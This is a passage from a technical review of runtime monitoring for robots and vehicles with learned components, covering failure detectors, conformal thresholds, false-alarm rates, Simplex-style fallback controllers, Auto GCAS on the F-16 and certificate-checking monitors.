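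One of their examples shows why both views are necessary. An agent had to find two figures in a video and invented them. Only judging the spans separately exposed a badly formatted tool call, and only judging the whole trace exposed that the agent kept repeating failed attempts.

These percentages are the share of reported errors that were real. Sanayei and colleagues, who also tested Sauron on TRAIL, measure the share of real errors that a method found. If a trace has five errors and a method reports only one of them, it scores 100% on the first measure and 20% on the second. Sauron beat two other judges on every measure in their study, but its results cannot be ranked against Madvil and colleagues' figures.

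### How practitioners monitor learned components

Leest and colleagues held focus groups with people from six organizations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. None of the systems discussed was a vehicle or a robot, and the researchers relied on participants' accounts without inspecting dashboards or incident records. The accounts are still a useful check on the research, because these teams have to find faults in systems that are already running.

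Teams in six of the seven groups tracked statistics of their models' predictions, which served as a general alarm for problems anywhere upstream. The most common problems were in the data rather than the models. Six groups reported data problems, such as tables that had failed to update or columns that arrived empty. Four reported gaps in monitoring where one part of the system hands data to another, often because different teams own the two parts. One practitioner wanted a data-quality check at every interface. More checks bring more false alarms, so one team acts only when several signals change together, such as when missing values increase and predictions shift.

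Many teams relied on people to judge whether an output was correct. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner said. These colleagues know about holidays, sales campaigns and supply problems that are not in the logs.

Tracing helped most when it showed where data had come from. Only two teams had graphs of how data flowed through their systems. One saw in its graph that the number of samples had dropped, checked the filters one by one and found the one responsible. A team without such a graph took two weeks to find a changed setting in the incoming data that had led to more wrong predictions several stages later.

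## Detecting when a learned component is unreliable

Robot A's camera detector produces an obstacle list for every frame, even one unlike anything in its training data. The correct list isn't available during operation, so a monitor has to estimate from indirect signs whether the detector's list is reliable. It can use the camera image, the network's intermediate values, the list itself, or how well the list agrees with other evidence.

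### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs and hazards

An unfamiliar input, a wrong output and a hazard to the whole system are different things, and each can occur without the other two:

| Situation | Unfamiliar input | Wrong output | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker wears a new kind of reflective suit, the detector still reports a person, and A stops | yes | no | no |
| On an ordinary frame, the detector mistakes a shadow for a person, and A stops in an empty aisle | no | yes | no |
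| B drives into the junction because a rack hides A from its camera | no | no | yes |

The second row has a counterpart in aviation. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) reports tests of two neural networks that use camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's center line. One network had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other had substantial errors far out on the opposite side. Both still guided the simulated aircraft satisfactorily because the steering controller tolerated the errors.

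A monitor for one of these conditions can therefore miss the others. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a design with two monitors. One checks for violated safety requirements, and the other checks whether engineers tested the current kind of situation before release. The version built for a delivery vehicle has only the first monitor. It uses lidar to look for obstacles in a zone that depends on speed and steering angle, and rejects camera images that are not sharp enough.

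### Confidence scores

The simplest sign that a classifier may be wrong is low confidence. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities, usually with the softmax function, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the highest probability is low. But softmax always divides 100% among the classes in the training data, so an object that belongs to none of them can still get a high probability. For example, a detector that scores 6 for "person" and 1 for "no person" is 99.3% confident, whether those scores come from a real person or a cardboard figure.

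*SAFE* (2025) tested confidence scores on robot arms run by vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models produce movements as tokens, so a detector can use the probability of the least likely token as a measure of confidence. The study measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Token confidence scored 0.56 on familiar tasks and 0.62 on new ones.

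### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input is from the training data. The detector first reduces each image to a list of numbers, x. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average of x over the training data and Σ describes how its components vary together. If there are two unrelated components, and an image is two standard deviations from the average on one and three on the other, then d² = 2² + 3² = 13.

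A novelty detector flags unfamiliar inputs, which do not always lead to failure. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that carries objects on a flat tray at full speed, so that an object may slide off. They tested ten versions of an existing novelty detector, trained only on successful runs. All ten flagged every run as a failure. In simulation, only 37 to 39% of these alarms were correct. A novelty detector can also miss errors, because a familiar image can still lead to a wrong output.

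### Activations inside the network

A monitor can also apply the distance measure to the network's internal activations. An image may be unusual in ways that hardly affect the decision, such as a repainted floor, but activations close to the output are more likely to reflect differences that do affect it. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares the last layer's activations with those from the training data. Its full monitor, which also checks the robot's plans, adds 1.3 to 2.2% to the time per decision.

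A detector based on distance tends to treat any new task as unfamiliar. In simulations reported in *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), one such detector scored 0.90 on tasks from its training data and 0.63 on other tasks. A small network trained on activations from both successful and failed runs scored 0.93 and 0.90, respectively, but training it requires failed runs, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect.

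Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by estimating how much of a task remains. They train a linear formula on the activations from successful runs only. If r is its estimate of the remaining fraction, t the time so far and μ the average duration of successful runs, the alarm score is

s = r − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose a task normally takes 20 s. After 12 s, 0.4 of it should remain. If the estimate from the activations is 0.7, the lag s is 0.3. A large enough lag triggers an alarm. This method scored 0.91 on familiar tasks and 0.90 on new ones. Each check takes 0.026 ms, compared with 550 ms for a separate vision-language model that watches the robot.

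Results on a real robot arm were less stable. When the arm poured coffee beans, the method scored 0.84 at identifying failing moments if its training data excluded that task, but 0.26, which is worse than guessing, if the data included it. Each task had only 20 test runs, so neither score is reliable. The researchers suspect that spilled beans are too small in the image to change the activations much.

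### Agreement over time and between sensors

Learned robot controllers often plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. The unused part of the old plan should roughly match the new one. Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 30, 32 and 34 cm at the next three moments, and the new plan puts it at 30, 27 and 24 cm. The plans differ by 0, 5 and 10 cm, or 5 cm on average. Seligmann and colleagues divide this average by the range of the new plan, here 6 cm, because the same disagreement matters more during slow, precise work. They also average over time, since a single change of plan may be justified.

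This check works well when a failing robot makes jerky movements. It misses a robot that moves smoothly but doesn't follow its instructions, or one that stops for no reason, because the robot's plans still agree with each other.

A monitor can also compare readings from different sensors. If A's camera puts a person at 6.0 m and its lidar at 2.0 m, at least one measurement is wrong, but the two readings alone do not show which. A radar reading of 2.1 m would indicate that the camera is wrong, provided that only one sensor has failed. If fog affects two sensors in the same way, their wrong readings may match and make the correct one look faulty.

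*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends this idea to a vehicle's whole perception system. It represents the available checks in a diagnostic graph, which links each check to the modules whose failure could affect its result. Its algorithms use the pattern of passed and failed checks to detect a failure and identify the faulty module. Some use logic, some use probabilities, and others learn from data. The paper also establishes limits on what such checks can identify.

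### Comparing and combining detectors

The *SAFE* study tested all of these approaches except cross-sensor checks. The table gives the average AUROC for a strong version of each:

| What the detector uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Spread among ten possible actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Agreement between successive plans | 0.74 | 0.74 |
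| Distance from stored activations | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Small network trained on activations | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The first and third rows cover fewer robot models than the others, so small differences mean little. Activations were the best source overall, but even the best detector ranked a failed run below a successful one 22% of the time on new tasks.

Several groups combine detectors because each kind misses different failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which compares successive plans to detect erratic movement and uses a vision-language model to detect when the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress.

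The rule for combining detectors can greatly affect both the share of failures caught and the number of false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, pair a detector for unfamiliar inputs with one for uncertain actions. When both had to agree before an alarm, the pair caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the maximum run time, but also flagged 35% of successful runs. When either could raise an alarm alone, the pair caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

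Seligmann and colleagues use two detectors, one that compares plans and one based on activations, and raise an alarm if either does. They report that only the combination worked well on nearly all tasks, but it can do worse than one detector alone. On a kitchen task, comparing plans scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. Adding the activation detector, which scored 0.62 by itself, lowered the score to 0.74.

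### Conformal thresholds

All these detectors produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from a number of successful runs. The engineer takes the highest score in each of n runs, sorts these scores and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

and α is the acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm. With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95.

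A new successful run brings the total to 100 scores, and its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds for any distribution of scores and covers the whole run, however many decisions it contains. Normal scores often change as a task progresses, so *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a threshold that varies over the run.

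The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. The guarantee also requires enough data. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each of their two real-world tasks, and with ten runs the simple method above cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new run and the calibration runs come from the same conditions and could have occurred in any order. If engineers calibrate A's monitor by day and the lights are dim at night, a night run is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking among the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues aimed for false-alarm rates of 1 to 10%, but their threshold with the guarantee flagged 16% of successful runs in tests that included altered objects and starting positions. A more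 sensitive threshold without the guarantee flagged 35%.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between the intended and actual false-alarm rates of an activation detector. They set its threshold to give 5% false alarms on validation data, but the rate on held-out tasks was 26.5%. Engineers therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate in the conditions where the robot will work.

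### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A false-alarm rate can sound low and still be far too high. At 10 decisions a second, A's detector makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour,

or one every 100 seconds.

The usual remedy is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious decisions in a row. If three are required and the errors are independent, the probability of a false alarm falls from 0.001 to 0.001³, or one in a billion. That is about one false alarm in three years of continuous operation. Waiting for three decisions delays detection by at least 0.2 s, in which a robot at 1 m/s travels 20 cm. The delay can be longer, because a monitor that flags a real fault on 90% of decisions has only a 73% chance of flagging the first three.

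In practice the errors are rarely independent, because glare on the lens lasts for many frames. Suppose each false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The 36 flagged decisions then come in about seven bursts an hour, and 64% of these last at least three decisions, so the monitor still raises between four and five false alarms an hour.

Temporal logic can express the persistence rule directly. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, the monitor for the runway system raises an alarm only if a heading error of more than 10° lasts for over 10 seconds. Shorter errors do not matter much because the controller corrects them, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a 10° error would drift almost 9 m sideways in 10 seconds. Römer and colleagues instead add up the scores from a short window of recent decisions. Without the window,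 one version of their monitor flagged most of the successful runs. Adding it delayed detection only slightly.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for a simulated arm that stops and starts over after every alarm, assuming that a restart takes as long as ten ordinary runs. Out of 1,000 runs, about 137 fail. A monitor that detects when the arm has stopped moving catches 121 of these failures and saves 87 time steps on each, which adds up to the time of about 11 restarts. A false alarm wastes the time of about 1.24 restarts, including the repeated attempt. The monitor therefore breaks even at about nine false alarms among the 863 successful runs, or 1%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms.

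Even a detector that recognized every failure at the start would be worth using only if its false alarm rate were no higher than 2.0 to 3.3%. However, a failed run in these simulations only wasted time. If a failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be worth accepting.

### How early do the warnings come?

Detection rates over a whole run can hide late alarms. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how many failures each monitor had caught at different points in a simulated run, with false alarms on 5% of successful runs:

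| Monitor | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress estimate from activations | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| Small network on current activations | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| Small network with memory of earlier activations | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Separate vision-language model, fine-tuned | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The second monitor caught the most failures but was the slowest.

A detector can also get a near-perfect score in simulation only because failed runs take longer. In the *RESCUE* simulations, every failed run continued until the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps had an AUROC of 1.000. Scoring the stopped-arm monitor on only the early part of each run lowered its AUROC from 0.98 to 0.64.

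A warning is early enough if it comes before the last moment at which anything can still help. For the robot with the tray, Shangguan and colleagues found this deadline by replaying each failed run with an emergency stop at different times. On real runs, their monitor caught 98.5% of failures in time, and 94.4% of its alarms were correct. On average, a correct alarm came 93% of the way to the deadline. They count a late alarm as an advantage because the robot keeps working for longer, but if the deadline is at 0.7 s, an alarm 93% of the way there leaves only about 0.05 s.

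In one run, the object would have fallen after 0.86 s. The robot slowed as the estimated risk rose and finished safely in 1.3 s, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 s.

For many failures in the *RESCUE* study, no alarm could have come early enough for the robot to recover by carrying on. On one set of tasks, only 14 of 66 failed runs had any recorded moment from which the robot would still have succeeded at least half the time. In those 14 runs, every monitor usually raised its alarm after the last such moment. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery movement, 34 of the 66 runs were recoverable.

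An alarm that comes before a failure begins may be a real early warning, or it may be a false alarm on a run that happened to fail later. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares a monitor that reads all the activations with one that reads only features with human-readable names. On two sets of simulated tasks, 29 to 38% of the first monitor's alarms came before the failure began, compared with 7 to 21% of the second's. On a real robot, the second monitor had an AUROC of 0.84 and 13% false alarms, but the test was so small that the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.00.

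### From separate monitors to one system-wide confidence

Engineers may have proved before release that a system is safe as long as its learned components stay within certain error limits. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose to monitor those assumptions and combine the results into one number. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof depends on six assumptions:

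- **A1:** the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers.
- **A2:** it moves as the model predicts.
- **A3:** the measured distance to an obstacle is accurate enough.
- **A4:** the measured position relative to the pipeline is accurate enough.
- **A5:** the detector misses no obstacles.
- **A6:** the detector reports no obstacles that don't exist.

Not all of these matter at once. If the detector reports an obstacle, it has not missed one, so A5 is irrelevant. If it reports none, A3 and A6 are irrelevant. By this reasoning, the system-wide condition is

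(no obstacle reported and A1, A2, A4, A5) or (obstacle reported and A1, A2, A3, A4, A6).

The paper's formula swaps A5 and A6, which would make the monitor check the wrong assumption.

Suppose the detector reports no obstacle, and the monitors' confidence in A1, A2, A4 and A5 is 99%, 98%, 95% and 97%. Multiplying these gives 89.4%, which is correct only if the assumptions fail independently. Ruchkin and colleagues warn against multiplying because murky water can cause several errors at once. Without knowing how the failures are related, one can say only that the combined confidence is between 89% (100% minus the four doubts of 1%, 2%, 5% and 3%) and 95% (the lowest of the four confidences).

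This figure is a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe, since a violated assumption doesn't always cause harm. The vehicle may misjudge an obstacle's distance and still pass it safely. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions brings the bound closer to the true probability. A later paper, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), derives a bound on the chance that the system is safe when its assumptions fail. It also breaks assumptions too complex to monitor into smaller ones that existing monitors can check.

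### Temporal rules over learned representations

The formulas in earlier sections use events such as "A enters", which some component has to recognize first. Visual conditions, such as "the gripper is holding an object", usually each need a separate classifier. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses reference images instead. A pretrained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. A condition holds if the embedding of the current camera image is close enough to that of a reference image. Engineers can combine these conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until".

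In one example, the rule is that the gripper must never hold the object. The reference images show an empty gripper, and each frame's distance from them must be at most 0.409. Four successive frames have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, which leave margins of about 0.08, 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02. The fourth frame, in which the gripper has grasped the object, therefore violates the rule.

Kapoor and colleagues can set the distance limit by conformal prediction, but their guarantee covers missed events, not false alarms. In a simulated driving task, the monitor recognized 93% of goal arrivals with this limit, up from 83%, but 79% of its reports were correct, down from 87%.

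On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method averaged an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for two novelty detectors. On five recordings of real robots, it scored 0.81 and put the stages of the task in the right order in four of them. A vision-language model scored 0.39, but it was small, so the comparison does not show how the method would perform against a strong one.

The method depends on the network giving different embeddings to scenes that differ in the relevant way. It got the order wrong in the one recording where the stages looked too similar. At the junction, an image of a robot just inside the line may have almost the same embedding as one of a robot just outside it. A position sensor would be a better basis for that rule.

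## Switching to a safe fallback when a monitor raises an alarm

An alarm about robot A's detector prevents harm only if a safer controller takes over the wheels or the unsafe command never reaches them. Engineers built these safeguards into engines, power plants and aircraft long before robots used machine-learned components.

### Watchdogs, plausibility checks and voting

A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that a program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the counter runs out, and the hardware restarts the processor or switches its outputs to a safe state, such as motors off. The timer catches a planner stuck in an endless loop but not one that sends wrong commands on time.

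Plausibility checks catch some wrong values by comparing related quantities, such as A's wheel speed and its change in position.

German carmakers combined both methods in a three-level design for engine control. The first level is the ordinary engine software, which turns the position of the accelerator pedal into torque. The second uses a simpler method to calculate the most torque that the pedal position could justify, and cuts the power if the engine appears to produce more. In the third, a separate chip checks the computer that runs the other two levels by sending it test questions, and disables the throttle if the answers are wrong or late. The design works because an engine has a safe state that is easy to reach, since reducing the torque slows the car down.

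Protection systems in power and chemical plants often use two-out-of-three voting. Three channels measure the same quantity, such as pressure, and the plant shuts down when at least two of them report danger. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous pressure. If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two miss it is

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

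If each channel also has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the same formula gives the chance of a needless shutdown. Shutting down on any single alarm would cut the chance of a miss to one in a million but raise the chance of a needless shutdown to about 3%. All these figures hold only if the channels' errors are independent. If a calibration error disables all three channels 0.1% of the time, the chance of a miss rises to about 0.13%, more than four times as high.

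### Simplex and ASTM F3269

The Simplex architecture applies the same approach to whole controllers. An unverified controller runs the system until a monitor detects danger, and then a simple, trusted one takes over. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler design can handle.

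The standards organization ASTM published a standard for this kind of architecture on drones, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) has its own names for the parts:

| Part | ASTM's name | On a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified controller | complex function | planner that relies on the camera detector |
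| Input checks | input manager | compares wheel speed with change in position |
| Monitor | safety monitor | compares the distance ahead with the stopping distance |
| Switch | RTA switch | passes on one controller's commands |
| Fallback controller | recovery function | applies the brakes |

Everything except the unverified controller must meet the safety standard that the controller's job would normally require. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, also explain that it requires a monitor that can detect misbehavior and a fallback that can keep the system safe for every condition in which the unverified controller operates. Where either is missing, engineers must add it or prohibit operation in that condition. For example, if a neural network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, braking to a stop is an adequate fallback. Braking would be useless after takeoff, so the network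 could not also fly the aircraft without another fallback.

When several monitors recommend different responses, the safety monitor must choose one and send it to the switch, following priorities the designer set in advance. The standard does not prescribe these priorities, and Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on how to choose between conflicting monitors.

### The last moment to brake

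*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states because a moving machine cannot stop instantly. The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the safety rule now. The safe set is usually smaller and contains only states from which the fallback controller can keep satisfying the rule indefinitely. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

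Formally, if x(t) is the state at time t and C is the safe set, then under the fallback controller

x(t₀) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for every t ≥ t₀.

Suppose a robot approaches a rack at v = 2 m/s and its fallback controller brakes at a = 1 m/s². It is in the constraint set as long as it hasn't touched the rack. To be in the safe set, it needs at least its braking distance:

v²/(2a) = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m.

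Checking and switching take another 0.3 s, during which the robot travels 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m. The monitor must therefore act while at least 2.6 m remain.

The 2.6 m stopping distance assumes that the robot does not speed up during the 0.3 s before the brakes engage. If the main controller could still be accelerating at 1 m/s², the robot would be moving at 2.3 m/s by then and would need about 3.3 m in total. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the original 2.6 m becomes 4.6 m, so a monitor that assumes a dry floor will act too late. If the obstacle is a person walking toward the robot at 1.4 m/s, the person covers about 3.2 m in the 2.3 s the robot takes to stop on a dry floor, so the two must be at least 5.8 m apart when the monitor raises the alarm.

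Engineers can write the safe set as a formula for a robot on a straight path. For more complicated machines, Hobbs and colleagues describe an implicit method, in which the monitor simulates the fallback from the current state and checks that it brings the machine to a known safe state, such as a standstill.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching from the planner's command to full braking is abrupt and often unnecessary. A safety filter instead chooses the allowed command closest to the one requested. If u_des is the requested command, the filter sends

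the u that minimizes ‖u − u_des‖, among all commands that keep the system in the safe set.

For the robot approaching the rack, the formula for the last moment to brake also gives a speed limit at each distance: 2 m/s with 2.6 m left, about 1.5 m/s with 1.6 m left, and 1 m/s with 0.8 m left. If the planner requests 1.8 m/s with 1.6 m left, the filter reduces the speed to 1.5 m/s and does not change the steering. At the same distance, the filter lets a request for 1.2 m/s through unchanged. The robot can always follow this limit without braking harder than 1 m/s².

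Both switches and filters treat the main controller as a black box, so engineers can replace the controller without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against relying on the safety mechanism alone and expect engineers to have some confidence in the main controller that doesn't depend on that mechanism.

A filter also has to find a suitable command in time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, warn that the optimization may have no solution at some step, or that the program may fail to find a good solution, which would leave the filter with no safe command to send.

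### Black-Box Simplex

The classic Simplex design needs a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance, which is difficult for a group of machines moving around each other. Mehmood and colleagues drop this requirement and check each fallback plan during operation:

1. The main controller proposes the next command.
2. The fallback controller extends it into a complete plan, for example "drive on for 0.1 s, then brake to a standstill".
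3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout and ends in a state that stays safe, the monitor stores it and sends its first command.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the last plan that passed.

The proof is by induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces a plan only with another safe one, so a safe plan is always available. The monitor and its model of the machine must be correct, but neither controller has to be. If a controller hangs and sends nothing, the monitor times out, much like a watchdog timer.

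Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that flew toward each other from the edge of a circle. The fallback was a set of collision-avoidance neural networks designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
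| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the neural networks alone made the aircraft take much larger detours.

The simulation is too slow for the larger groups. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds, so a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for all 15 aircraft between decisions. The aircraft need almost two minutes to cross the circle, so a working version would need faster code or many processors in parallel. But a check that allowed for sensor error took about 1.5 ms for seven simulated ground robots with simpler motion.

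### Returning control

A fallback that brakes to a standstill keeps the robot safe, but somebody then has to restart it. If control returns automatically and the same threshold governs both switches, the robot can alternate rapidly between the fallback and the planner, which engineers call chattering. For example, the robot starts to brake at 2.6 m, but once it has slowed to 1.9 m/s it needs only about 2.4 m to stop, so control returns to the planner, which accelerates again. The usual solution is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it over, such as half a meter more than the minimum distance.

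In Black-Box Simplex, control returns as soon as a new plan passes the check. In one test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle, and the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All 12 still reached their targets without a collision.

In Neural Simplex, a Simplex variant for neural-network controllers, the system can retrain the network after it produces an unsafe command and later give it control again. Successful retraining makes interventions rarer, but the fallback protects the system even if retraining makes the network worse, because the safety argument does not depend on the network.

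The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard noted that repeated takeovers by the fallback during one mission may indicate a faulty main controller. It also advised manufacturers to minimize unnecessary takeovers, which undermine users' confidence.

### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses this architecture on fighter aircraft, with the pilot as the unverified controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software uses precise navigation, a model of the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override the system.

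Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved an F-16 in May 2016 after a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student could not respond to the automatic voice warnings, "altitude" and then "pull up", or to the instructor's three radio calls. Auto GCAS then recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), such a blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery, so a warning alone would not have worked.

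Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014 and that it saved two pilots within four months. Lockheed Martin says more than 600 F-16s have it. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the Navy will begin installing it on two more aircraft types.

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said on December 2, 2026, that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an article about Israel's plan to install the system. This count may be out of date, because The Aviationist reports that in 2022 the Air Force had already credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists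 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved.

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an intact aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98% of these crashes. Counts of rescues cannot confirm this claimed capability, because they leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent and pull-ups that were not needed.

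Unneeded pull-ups matter because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. A more cautious monitor would interrupt attack runs and give pilots a reason to override it. Intervening so late leaves little room for error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position. The system's task is also easier than that of a monitor on a road vehicle, since the ground doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance. Avoiding other aircraft requires a separate system.

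### NASA's proof of the switching logic

Researchers at NASA have used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to establish when switching is safe. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, applied their method to a braking vehicle, and they extended it to drones in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. Their theorem guarantees safety if engineers can prove three things about a particular system:

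- **Start:** the system starts in a safe state, from which either the main controller may run or the fallback can take over.
- **Handover:** while the main controller runs, the system stays safe between checks, and whenever the monitor finds that it must switch, the fallback can still succeed.
- **Fallback:** from any such state, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The second condition limits the time between checks. The main controller can be a black box, although engineers still need to know limits such as the top speed. For systems that return control to the main controller, another condition requires that it be allowed to run at the moment of return.

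In one example, a drone moves sideways to avoid another drone coming toward it. If the two must stay a distance D apart and the drone accelerates sideways at A, the maneuver takes √(2D/A) seconds. With a top speed of V for each drone and at most τ seconds between checks, the monitor must trigger before the gap shrinks to

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

For D = 8 m, A = 4 m/s², V = 10 m/s and τ = 0.5 s, this is 8 + 20 × 2.5 = 58 m. The main controller resumes once the drones have passed each other and are more than 8 m apart again.

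A proof applies only to the exact formula in it, and copying a formula into a paper or a program can introduce errors. In another example, one drone follows another, and the monitor has to switch to the fallback before the gap is too small for the follower to brake in time. For a speed difference of 2 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² and 0.3 s between checks, the printed formula adds only 1.955 m to the required separation. Braking alone takes 2 m, and the delay between checks adds 0.6 m, so the printed formula must be wrong.

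### Can a road vehicle's monitor be simple enough?

Jackson and colleagues argue that Simplex is poorly suited to road vehicles. On an aircraft, the controller may be the hardest part to verify, but on a car, that part is perception. A verified fallback controller is of little use if an unverified neural network tells it that the road is empty. They want a monitor with three qualities:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough to prove correct.
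- **Sensitive:** it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the car is really in danger.

They argue that a conventional monitor can have any two of these properties but not all three. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when at least 10% of the lidar points ahead are closer than the stopping distance. Heavy snow can trigger it on an empty road, while a motorcycle may fill too little of the view to trigger it. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Software that recognizes snowflakes could reduce both, but it would make the monitor harder to verify. Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, is simple and useful but sometimes brakes too late to avoid a crash.

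This argument rests on examples rather than proof, and it is convincing mainly for crowded roads. In a warehouse, where there is no snow and stopping a robot causes few problems, a simple monitor that stops them too often may be acceptable.

In this design, the unverified controller does the difficult work and must supply evidence that the monitor can check. Before the car continues, the controller selects lidar points that show the lane is clear and sends them to the monitor as a certificate. Each point shows that a laser beam traveled that far without hitting anything. The sensor signs its readings digitally, so the controller can choose among them but cannot invent or alter them.

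The monitor then checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points extend to all edges of the lane, and that no gap between them is too large. If the largest gaps are 10 cm wide and 20 cm high, no object that exceeds both dimensions can be closer than the stopping distance. In snow, the controller leaves out the points that hit snowflakes. If it also leaves out the points that hit a real obstacle, the gap is too large and the monitor rejects the certificate.

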